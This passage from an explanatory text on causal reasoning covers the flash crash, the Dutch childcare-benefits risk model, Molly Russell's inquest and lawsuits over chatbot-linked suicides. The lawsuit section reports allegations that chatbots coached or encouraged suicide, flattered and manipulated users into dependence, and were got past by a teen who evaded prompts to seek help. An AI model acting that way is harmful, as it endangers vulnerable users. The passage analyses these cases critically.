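The regulators disagree with CME Group about the trigger, and the government disagrees with Aldrich and colleagues about whether Sarao contributed to the fragility. Most of the other accounts are compatible. It is now widely accepted that the market was already nervous and short of buyers, that the steep fall appeared first in the E-mini and spread to shares, and that fast traders could hold only a small part of what others were selling. The regulators' description of the sell program is also widely accepted, but there is still disagreement about how important the program was.

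A simulation by Aldrich and colleagues shows why the program's importance is hard to determine. At each step, the computer picked either an "ordinary" trader, who bought or sold at random, or one of two fast traders. If the price had just dropped by two price steps, a fast trader sold to everyone bidding the best price, then offered to buy and sell at lower prices. It did the reverse after a rise. A run counted as a crash if the price moved by more than 5 per cent within about a minute. In a second version, the ordinary trader was about 9 per cent more likely to sell, to represent Waddell & Reed.

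| Ordinary trader's share of turns | Crashes in 100 runs | Crashes in 100 runs with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 30% | 70 | 81 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |

When ordinary traders take 70 per cent of the turns, the extra selling doubles the number of crashes, so its excess fraction is a half. When they take only 10 per cent, the excess fraction is about 13 per cent, because the market would usually have crashed anyway. The same sale therefore has a smaller share in causing crashes when the market is already more fragile. The argument for clearing Sarao, that other conditions were enough to explain the crash, could also be used to clear Waddell & Reed in a fragile enough market.

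The figures should not be applied to 6 May, because the simulated fast traders always trade in the direction the price is moving, while Kirilenko and colleagues found that real ones did so for only a few seconds before reversing. The model shows that this kind of interaction can produce a crash, but not how likely one was that afternoon.

### Why deleting one program is not a clean test

Replaying the day's orders without the sell program would not reliably show whether the price would still have fallen, because the other orders were partly responses to it.

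Suppose the sell program sells 100 contracts to fast trader A, who sells them to fast trader B, who sells them to a pension fund, each time at a lower price. An analyst deletes the program's order and replays the rest. A's sale is still in the record, so A now sells 100 contracts that it never bought, and the price falls almost as far as before. The program appears to have had little effect only because the replay includes a sale that A would have had no reason to make.

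Deleting the fast traders causes the opposite problem, because the program's recorded orders depend on their trades. The three sales above total 300 contracts, so a program that sells 9 per cent of volume would sell 27 more in the next minute. If the program had sold directly to the pension fund, the volume would have been 100 and it would have sold only nine more.

Volvo could simulate the Tempe crash with its own automatic braking switched on because Elaine Herzberg would probably have kept walking across the road in much the same way. In a market, changing one participant's behavior quickly changes the prices that all the others react to, so investigators can't assume the others would have acted as they did. The same difficulty arises when investigators rerun one of several interacting AI agents from its trace, the stored record of its inputs and actions.

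A better replay would let every other trader make new decisions. But Aldrich and colleagues point out that outside analysts lack the programs' specifications and cannot reproduce the human traders' decisions. As with the warehouse robot, the answer would also depend on what the analyst substitutes for the sale, such as no sale or a sale of the same 75,000 contracts over several days.

Researchers can instead ask which rules would make such a crash less likely. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011), in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*, ran nine simulations of a market that reproduced the main features of the day. This approach depends on assumptions about how traders behave, but it does not require identifying the decisive program. Some precautions make sense even while the cause is in dispute. The maximum delay for reporting trades made away from the exchanges fell from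 90 seconds to 30 in November 2010 and to 10 in 2013, although nobody had established whether late prices helped cause the crash.

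## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a risk-scoring model or the law

For years, until 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to pay back large sums in childcare benefit, often because of small mistakes. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. The tax administration had used a machine-learning model to choose which applications staff should check, and the model gave higher risk scores to people who were not Dutch citizens. Some accounts focus on the model, and others on the law and the officials, ministers and judges who applied it. In the flash crash, nobody could remove one program and work out what the others would have done. The Dutch case is easier to analyse because the choice of whom to check and the penalty for a mistake were separate steps.

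### From an application to a debt

The Dutch government reimburses working or studying parents for a third to 96 per cent of their childcare costs, and the poorest families get the highest percentage. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. A department of the tax administration, called the benefits office here, runs the scheme.

From 2013 the office scored new applications and changes with a "risk classification model". *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the fullest description. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare centre. The points determined a risk score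 between 0 and 1. According to a member of staff, the 100 applications with the highest scores went to reviewers each month. The office also gave a different account, in which reviewers in principle checked everything that scored above 0.8 and then the highest scores below that.

The reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score, but they could hold up a payment and ask the parent for documents. A member of staff, not the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to the benefit.

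The outcome then depended on a strict reading of the law, which a parliamentary committee described in the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill. If they had not paid their full share, or had made some other administrative error, the office could set the whole benefit at zero. Under this "all or nothing" approach, a family that received €10,000 and failed to pay €500 of its own share would have to repay the full €10,000.

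A second rule made such debts harder to repay. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that if parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. Those parents could not get a personal repayment plan and, according to the parliamentary committee, had to clear the debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. The family in the example would have had to pay €417 a month. Parents who could not pay might lose their car or their home. The first rule could push a family over the €3,000 threshold, since a family that owed only €500 would have stayed below it.

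Parents could also have their payments stopped without a high risk score. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team, known as CAF, to investigate childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud. The benefits office then stopped payments to all the parents at an agency, sometimes without warning, before anyone had investigated them individually. One of these cases, CAF 11, affected 232 families. The tax administration said that the team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores but did not use the model to choose its cases. That statement may be unreliable, because in 2017 the administration told the data protection authority that it did not select people for checks by nationality, and in 2019 the head of the benefits office conceded that the administration's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

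### What each inquiry could see

The data protection authority had the best evidence about the model itself. It visited the benefits office twice, questioned staff and obtained training results and eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019. These show that the model used a yes-or-no indicator for Dutch citizenship until October 2018, when the office dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors. The office said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the authority could not confirm this because the office had not documented the earlier training.

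The authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It said a better indicator would have been whether the applicant was legally entitled to the benefit, as many foreign residents are. It also condemned the use of nationality in fraud investigations. In one case, officials requested data on all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, and in their own analysis they found no link between nationality and abuse.

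The authority could find discrimination because a greater chance of being checked was enough of a disadvantage, so it did not have to show that anyone had lost money. It also did not count the families whom reviewers would not have checked without the indicator. Its extract from the May 2018 scorecard shows 8 points for one answer to the citizenship question and minus 1 for the other. Without the points for the other indicators, nobody can tell how often this nine-point difference changed whether a family was checked.

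The parliamentary committee that reported in December 2020 investigated what ministers and senior officials had known. It heard witnesses under oath over eleven days in November and obtained government documents, although some arrived late or incomplete. Its remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality, which the data protection authority had already examined. The report's limited coverage of the model is therefore not evidence that the model contributed little to the harm.

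The committee blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax administration and the courts. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation and also contains the highest court for benefit disputes, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the benefits office had to apply the rules mechanically. The judges then upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, which the committee thought went beyond what the law required. The Council of State's judges abandoned the approach in a ruling of October 2019, which supports the committee's view, since the statute had evidently allowed a milder reading all along.

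Amnesty International did not have access to the model and relied on the data protection authority's report, parliamentary papers and replies from the government. It concentrated on the model because it thought other investigators had neglected it, and it stated that it did not attribute all the harm to the discrimination it described. The authority wrote that a high score could lead to a delayed payment, but Amnesty made the stronger claim that suspension was the "immediate effect" of selection.

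In 2022 the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, used data on everyone who had received the benefit in 2014 and 2018 to compare how often the benefits office had checked people of foreign and Dutch origin. It found that the office's methods had affected people of foreign origin considerably more often. In 2014 they were twice as likely to be refused automatic payment, according to Dutch News' *Ethnic minority parents were treated more harshly by tax officials* (2022). The institute treated its findings as grounds for presuming indirect discrimination, so the benefits office must prove otherwise in each individual complaint. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that some people had been more likely to face a manual review and called the inequality unintended.

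Parliament then held a full inquiry, with 40 public hearings in 2023. The House of Representatives' report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), covers fraud policy across social security. It gives what safety engineers would call a systemic account, which includes flawed laws, budget cuts, and failures by the courts and parliament itself. The 2020 committee had been told to leave the role of parliament largely aside, but the new inquiry concluded that MPs had pushed for the tough policy and passed poor laws. It also found that the way the government used risk profiles had violated the right to equal treatment.

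| Investigator | Main evidence | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020 | Site visits, staff statements, internal documents | Scorecards and training results |
| House of Representatives, 2020 | Sworn testimony and government documents | Taken from the data protection authority |
| Amnesty International, 2021 | Published reports and government replies | Inferred from the data protection authority's report |
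| College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022 | Data on all recipients in two years | Whom it selected |
| House of Representatives, 2024 | 40 hearings, documents | Part of a wider study of risk profiling |

### Where they disagree

Amnesty and the data protection authority disagree about whether the discrimination was racial. The authority found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination, because the office had not combined nationality with data such as country of birth, had not aimed to distinguish people by race, and could not have foreseen that it would do so. Amnesty called the same facts racial profiling because the indicator assumed that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. More information about the model would not settle this, since the authority was judging the office's purpose and foresight, while Amnesty was judging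 the assumption behind the indicator.

The citizenship indicator also leaves some of the pattern unexplained. The model counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch, yet Dutch people of Surinamese and Caribbean origin were over-represented among the victims. The government said in 2022 that nobody had analysed why. Other indicators may have singled them out. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022) reported a discriminatory effect from a second indicator in an analysis of people whom staff had checked after the model selected them. That indicator was based on the age of a person's citizen service number, which is presumably lower for recent immigrants. The agency investigations may also have contributed, as may officials who could see some second nationalities on their screens.

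Investigators also disagree about what happened to the scores after the office had calculated them. The 2024 inquiry concluded that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse. The consultancy PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), which examined the wider use of the scores, found that their use in joint enforcement work had not directly led the office to cut or stop anyone's benefit. Both findings could be right if a high score made officials more suspicious of a family they were already investigating.

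The inquiries disagree much less than their titles suggest about whether to blame the model or the law. The model affected whom the office checked, and the law and its application determined what happened to a family once a reviewer found a mistake.

### Who is harmed, and how badly

An invented example shows how much these two effects differ. Suppose 20,000 families, half of them Dutch citizens, each receive €10,000 a year. In each half, one family in five has made a mistake worth €500. The office can check 600 families. If it picks them at random, it checks 300 from each half and finds 60 mistakes in each. If a model makes non-citizens twice as likely to be checked, the office checks 200 citizens and 400 non-citizens.

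| How the office selects | Citizens who must repay | Non-citizens who must repay | Total repaid, all or nothing | Total repaid, only the €500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 60 | 60 | €1.2 million | €60,000 |
| Non-citizens twice as likely | 40 | 80 | €1.2 million | €60,000 |

The biased model moves 20 debts from citizens to non-citizens without changing the total. The milder repayment rule cuts the total by 95 per cent, but non-citizens still face twice as many checks and debts as citizens.

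In practice the repayment rule was not neutral either, because poorer families received more benefit and so had more to pay back when the office set their benefit at zero.

The example assumes that the model is no better than chance at finding mistakes. A more accurate model does more damage when the penalty is out of proportion to the mistake. If the model doubled the share of checks that find a mistake, from 20 per cent to 40, the office would recover another €60,000 in overpayments under the milder rule. Under the all-or-nothing rule, 120 more families would each owe €10,000.

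### If the office had chosen at random

A non-citizen family that the biased model picked would have had only a 3 per cent chance of a check in a random draw of 600 from 20,000, so the model was almost certainly a but-for cause of that family's debt. The total harm would have been the same under a random draw, however, because somebody else would have been picked instead. The excess fraction among the non-citizens who must repay is only (80 − 60) / 80, or a quarter, but as with the warehouse robots, that figure is just a lower bound on the chance that the model caused a particular family's loss.

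The answer changes again if the analyst removes only the citizenship indicator from the model. According to the tax administration, an application needed points on several indicators to get a high score. Many of the same families would therefore probably still have been near the top of the list.

No inquiry tested random selection on the real data, but there is good evidence that the scandal could have happened without the model. The 2020 committee found that the office was already stopping payments to whole groups of parents, and setting benefits at zero for errors, before the model came into use in 2013. The model may also have selected too few applications to account for most of the victims. If reviewers took 100 applications a month, the model selected about 8,000 between April 2013 and November 2019, but 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021. The comparison is rough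 because some of those parents may turn out not to have been victims, and the number of reviews could have been much higher if the office checked every score above 0.8.

The office also had a financial target that did not depend on how it chose families. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to earn back every year by reducing incorrect payments. With the invented figures, it could do that by taking €10,000 from each of 2,500 families, but at €500 each it would have needed 50,000 families. If random checks had found fewer mistakes, officials might have checked more people to meet the target.

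Some of the worst harm came well after selection. The authorities took between 2,000 and 3,000 children from their homes after their parents had received repayment orders, according to Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025). A committee interviewed 35 children and 61 parents, and concluded that none of these children would have gone into care if somebody had dealt with the effects of the accusation earlier. The families had volunteered, so the finding cannot show how many other removals had the same cause. But where debt and years without help did break up a family, they would have done so even if the office had picked that family at random.

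## Molly Russell's inquest and the chatbot lawsuits: causation when the harm is suicide

In 2022 a London coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, aged 14. Recommendation systems had shown her large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide. Families in the United States have since sued the makers of AI chatbots over other deaths. Causation is harder to establish in these cases than in the Dutch one, where investigators could trace a family's debt to a written rule. A suicide rarely has one clear cause, and the person who could best explain it has died. People in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK.

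### The evidence at the inquest

Molly lived in Harrow, north London, and died in November 2017. Her family told the inquest that she had been quieter and more withdrawn over her last year but had seemed brighter in the last couple of months. In her final six months she saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts. *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded, reports that 2,100 of them, about one in eight, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest also emailed her suggestions, including "10 depression pins you might like".

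The coroner's independent expert was a child psychiatrist, Navin Venugopal. BBC News' *Molly Russell* reported his view that the material would "certainly affect her and made her feel more hopeless". He reasoned partly from his own reaction, since viewing the posts over a short period had disturbed his sleep for weeks, and Molly was a depressed child who had seen them over months.

The court also saw a note Molly wrote two days after watching a video, in language identical to the video's. This was the most direct evidence because it concerned Molly herself rather than how such posts might affect a typical child. But a depressed girl might also remember a video because it expressed what she already felt. Venugopal was more cautious here, and said that such material "could have an impact" on someone in that frame of mind.

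Accounts of the hearing mention no psychiatrist who disagreed with him. The companies' witnesses spoke mainly about whether the content was safe. Elizabeth Lagone, head of health and wellbeing at Instagram's owner, Meta, described many of the posts as cries for help and thought it safe for people to express themselves, but apologised for posts that had broken Instagram's rules. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted that his site had not been safe when Molly used it. Whether a site was safe in general, or a post was within its rules, does not establish whether the posts harmed Molly.

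The coroner depended on the companies for much of the evidence. Leigh Day, the family's solicitors, wrote in *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) that Meta provided more than 1,200 of the posts less than a month before the inquest began.

### What "more than minimal" means

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly's death resulted from self-harm, and that at the time she was depressed and affected by harmful material she had seen online. He thought it would not be safe to record suicide, according to Gizmodo's *Instagram and Pinterest ‘Contributed’ to Teen’s Self-Inflicted Death*. He found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. He said the material had probably harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". *Social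 media content contributed to teenager’s death* (Dyer, 2022) called this the first British inquest verdict to blame a suicide partly on social media content.

The phrase "more than minimal" comes from the legal test for causation at inquests. *Conclusions*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's official guidance for coroners in England and Wales, sets separate tests for the likelihood and size of a contribution. The coroner must think it more likely than not that something contributed to the death, and the contribution must be more than minimal, negligible or trivial.

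This test is much broader than but-for causation. In 2023 the Court of Appeal considered the death of Jodey Whiting, who took her own life after a government department stopped her benefits. Parklane Plowden's *Dove v Assistant Coroner for Teesside [2023] EWCA Civ 289* explains that the appeal judges thought the lower court was wrong to ask whether she would have died but for the department's failings. A coroner may ask whether an act worsened someone's mental health, which then led to the death. Doughty Street Chambers' *Dove (Part 1)* (2023) quotes Lady Justice Whipple, who called causation at an inquest "a broader concept".

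Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that online content substantially deepened the depression that led to a girl's death, but thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that she would have lived if she had never seen it. A coroner who accepts this evidence should find that the content contributed to her death, but a civil court that applies the but-for test should find that the claimant has not proved causation.

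Molly's father, Ian Russell, said that if the content had been safe, his daughter "would probably still be alive". He may be right, but the coroner did not have to decide that but-for claim and did not do so. The family also said that the inquest had formally held technology platforms responsible. The finding was narrower, because coroners may not decide civil liability.

Some claims still fail the inquest test. Steve Dymond died after appearing on the television programme *The Jeremy Kyle Show*. The coroner found it possible, but not probable, that the experience had added to his distress (Asprey and Baskett, *A review on causation in the Coroner’s Court*).

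A finding of contribution was enough for Walker to recommend changes. He sent his report on preventing future deaths, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, his concerns included the lack of separate platforms for adults and children, the absence of age checks at sign-up and the use of algorithms to supply content.

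### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders, Google and Google's parent company in a federal court in Florida, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law.

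In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's survey of court records, quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in it, such as missing age checks, but not for claims arising from its ideas or expressions.

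That distinction affects what a family would have to prove about cause. If the claim concerns missing age checks, the family has to show what would have happened if the app had checked ages. A child might have been turned away, or might have lied about their age or found another chatbot. If the claim concerns the conversations, the family has to show what would have happened if the chatbot had answered the same child differently.

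Judge Conway did not decide whether the app had contributed to the boy's death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The parties then agreed to settle, and Garcia dropped the case in October 2026 and cannot bring it again. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the court record, and a settlement does not show what caused a death. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

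### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had been using ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). He died in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, accusing the chatbot of coaching him to take his own life (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI replied in November that a full reading of the chat history showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that, for years before first using it, he had shown several risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The company also blamed his misuse of the product.

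| What families allege | What companies reply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot isolated the user or deepened an illness | The user was already ill | How the illness would have developed without the chatbot |
| It gave harmful answers | The user evaded safeguards or broke the terms of use | Whether the user would have been in the same danger without those answers |
| It failed to discourage suicide | It repeatedly told the user to seek help | Whether a different response would have changed what the user did |

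Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but they are much weaker evidence that ChatGPT contributed nothing, since an existing illness can get worse. The coroner found that online content contributed to Molly Russell's death, although she was already depressed when she saw much of it.

The 100 messages about seeking help show that the chatbot responded to signs of danger, but they don't show what else it told him between those messages. The family and OpenAI could both be accurately describing parts of the same conversations. A test of three popular chatbots supports this possibility. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots need to fix suicide response* (2025) reports that the chatbots generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still cause harm.

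A California jury would probably face a harder causal question than Walker did. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, which resembles the inquest test. But the instruction can add a but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. American courts have also often treated suicide as an independent act that ends the defendant's legal responsibility, although there are exceptions. A jury could therefore accept that a chatbot made a boy's illness worse and still have to find for its maker.

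The Raine case does not appear to have produced a ruling on causation by early December 2026. Moen found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October.

### Later suits and an English inquest

The allegations now cover people with very different histories. North Carolina parents suing Google over its Gemini chatbot on school laptops describe their 13-year-old daughter as "once-healthy", according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a claimant with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

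If a child was well before using a chatbot, the change is easier to see, but many mental illnesses first appear in adolescence. A man with a long-standing illness has to separate the chatbot's effect from another episode that might have come without it. His vulnerability would not by itself excuse the company, because American courts generally hold defendants responsible for the harm they cause even when the injured person was unusually vulnerable, but he must still prove that the chatbot made him worse.

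Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. A state may be able to prove that a company misled the public without proving that its chatbot caused any particular death. A victory for the states would therefore do little to establish causation in the families' cases.

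In the same week, lawyers from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four more private suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The group had already filed a dozen cases with other lawyers, and California's courts are handling many of them together.

An English inquest has also considered the May 2025 death of a 16-year-old from Hampshire who had used ChatGPT. A police officer told the hearing that the boy had been able to evade the chatbot's prompt to seek help. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, an automated news summary, reports that the inquest concluded that he died by suicide. The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the chatbot's failure "directly contributed to his death".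 The database labels that sentence as AI-generated. It is not a coroner's finding, though someone counting deaths in such databases could easily mistake it for one.

### When psychiatrists disagree

An inquest in north Wales shows how experts can disagree even when they have detailed medical records. Leah Smith, 27, died in 2017 after a sudden psychotic illness, having waited weeks to see a psychiatrist in person. *R (Carole Smith) v HM Assistant Coroner for North West Wales* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the High Court's account of the evidence.

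The coroner's expert, Dinesh Maganty, had never met her, but concluded that her death was probably "entirely preventable" with better treatment. He said that more than 99 per cent of patients treated for an illness like hers do not take their own lives in the next few years. Majid Mehr, the psychiatrist who saw her three days before the act that led to her death, had judged her risk to be low but not absent, and he defended the choice of her first drug. Maganty admitted "an element of hindsight bias", and Mehr was defending his own treatment of her.

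The coroner criticised the care but could not say that the delay had probably affected what Smith did. The High Court upheld her decision and repeated a warning from an earlier case that general statistics alone are unlikely to prove causation in one person's death.

Maganty's figure also doesn't show how much difference good treatment makes. Nearly all patients survive such an illness with good treatment, but nearly all may survive it without good treatment too. Suppose one in 1,000 well-treated patients dies, compared with two in 1,000 badly treated patients. Good treatment would then have prevented half the deaths among the badly treated, a share known as the excess fraction. If 1.25 in 1,000 badly treated patients die instead, the excess fraction is only a fifth. More than 99 per cent of patients survive in all these groups. A chatbot company makes the same mistake when it cites the millions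 of people who use its product without harm as evidence that the product did not cause a death.

### Illness as a cause and an effect of heavy use

Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people may not provide the missing second rate, because depression may lead people to use chatbots more often. In this invented population of a million people, chatbots have no effect on anyone's risk of suicide, but depressed people have ten times the risk of others and are five times as likely to be heavy users.

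| Group | Heavy users | Deaths in a year | Other people | Deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 50,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Not depressed | 90,000 | 9 | 810,000 | 81 |
| Everyone | 140,000 | 59 | 860,000 | 131 |

Heavy users die at a rate of 42 per 100,000 and other people at 15 per 100,000, so the relative risk is about 2.8. An analyst who took this at face value would attribute almost two-thirds of the deaths among heavy users to chatbots, when chatbots caused none of them.

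Comparing depressed heavy users only with other depressed people corrects the error in this example, and the difference disappears. But if heavy use had made some of those people depressed, the same correction would hide real harm, because it would compare people whom the chatbot had made ill with people who were equally ill for other reasons. An analyst therefore needs to know how ill people were before they started using a chatbot heavily. If illness and use increase each other for months, even that one measurement is not enough, and two competent analysts can choose different corrections and get opposite answers.

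### What trials of chatbots have found

Two trials published in 2025 avoid part of this problem by assigning people at random. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. They gave about half of them access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group.

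This is good evidence that a chatbot can help people with depression, at least when specialists design it and staff monitor the conversations, as they did here. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose or companion chatbots. The results are also only averages. The changes had a standard deviation of about six points in each group, so some people in both groups probably got worse, and nobody can tell which of them would have done better in the other group.

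The second trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT itself for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked for OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, and spent less time with other people.

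However, the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also lacked a group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

Neither trial could measure an effect on suicide. At 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly the US rate, researchers who followed 981 people for four weeks would expect about 0.01 deaths. Detecting a difference would take far more people and time, and it would be unethical to expose people to a chatbot to see whether more of them died. Evidence about deaths must therefore come mostly from comparing people who chose how much to use chatbots, which brings back the problem that illness can lead to heavy use.

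These trials bear on general causation, whether chatbots can affect mental health. For specific causation, whether a chatbot affected a particular person who died, the most useful evidence is the order of events. Medical and school records, messages to friends and relatives' memories can show whether the person's illness changed before or after their chatbot use did. The chat history adds the person's own words, and is far more detailed than a list of the posts Molly Russell had saved. But if the illness worsened as chatbot use increased, the records may support both the family's account that the chatbot made their child worse and the company's account that an ill child turned to it for help.

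## Why trained analysts reach different causes from the same facts

In most of the disputes so far, the investigators had different duties, different evidence or something to protect. Analysts can disagree even without those differences. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) gave 30 safety professionals the same account of the Tempe crash, the same training and the same lists of contributory factors, and their analyses still matched only weakly to moderately.

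Safety science has no agreed method for identifying the causes of an accident. Root cause analysts trace events back until they find something worth fixing. Counterfactual analysts count as a cause anything that, had it been different, would have prevented the harm. Systemic analysts look for controls that failed and ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Many investigators borrow from all three approaches.

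### Tracing back to a root cause

The root cause procedure in *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* follows recommendations from the US Department of Energy and NASA. The analyst charts the events and conditions that led to the accident, then adds to the chart by asking which safeguards should have stopped the harm and what had changed from normal. After applying the but-for test, the analyst identifies the root causes by working up through the levels of management and looking for broken rules.

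The chapter uses a 1999 fire on the bulk carrier *Nanticoke* to illustrate several methods. Fuel leaked from a filter on a generator and ignited on a hot surface. An engineer had cleaned the filter that afternoon and reused an old copper gasket because the ship carried no spares. Somebody had also earlier removed grooves in the filter cover that helped the gasket seal. An analyst could call the engineer's work, the missing spares or the modified cover the root cause.

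This approach is useful because it produces a short list of practical fixes, such as stocking gaskets and restoring the grooves. The main objection is that the analyst chooses where to stop. The ship had no spares for some reason, perhaps a purchasing policy, which would have had its own causes.

Root cause analysts can reply that they stop at a practical point, the last cause that somebody can change and that would otherwise lead to more accidents. This works well for an organisation deciding what to repair, but the "somebody" is usually whoever commissioned the analysis. A shipowner's analyst may stop at purchasing, while a regulator's may go on to ask why no inspector noticed the modified cover. According to the chapter, commercial barriers can also keep investigators from learning how other companies are managed, so some will stop at the last company that answers their questions.

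### Keeping whatever would have prevented the harm

A counterfactual analyst applies the but-for test to each earlier event. In Multilinear Events Sequencing, another method in *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, the analyst describes each event as one actor doing one thing at one time, without adjectives, and places the events on a timeline. The analyst then checks that the events leading to each step were necessary and sufficient for it. If they were not sufficient, the timeline has a gap and the analyst needs more evidence.

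This check turns a story into claims that other people can test. On the *Nanticoke*, a fuel leak and a hot surface were each necessary for the fire, and together they were enough. The notation can also affect which cause an analyst records. Investigators could not tell whether the hot surface was an uncovered exhaust manifold or a tap sticking out of the engine, and the method has no symbol for "either", so the chapter's chart gives the whole generator as the source of ignition.

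The but-for test produces too many causes. For the *Nanticoke* fire, it would include the cargo contract that put the ship at sea and the invention of the marine generator. Counterfactual analysts usually reply that they count only departures from normal, and in this method the chart starts with the first disturbance to a stable process. Somebody then has to decide what was normal, which can be difficult. The chapter's example is NASA's Mars Surveyor '98 programme, in which the working relationship between the contractor and the agency's laboratory kept changing, so there was never a stable state to disturb.

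### What hindsight does to the analyst

Critics also object that counterfactual analysis invites hindsight, because the analyst already knows the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested the effect of this knowledge. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome had been. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence reporting a different outcome as true for each group, so three groups read a false outcome.

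In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had not. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the estimate for a British victory rose from 34 to 57 per cent. The reported outcome also changed which facts students considered important. Students who believed the British had won rated the importance of British officers becoming cautious after early defeats at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. Accident investigators face the same bias when they decide which events to include on the chart.

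Some of the increase may be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff accepted that nobody can prove the correct probability of a single war. His second experiment is therefore more troubling for investigators. Students asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome still overestimated what they would have known.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one successful replication of the work and two failed ones. The success, in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and one concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. The effect is probably real, but it seems less dependable than its fame suggests.

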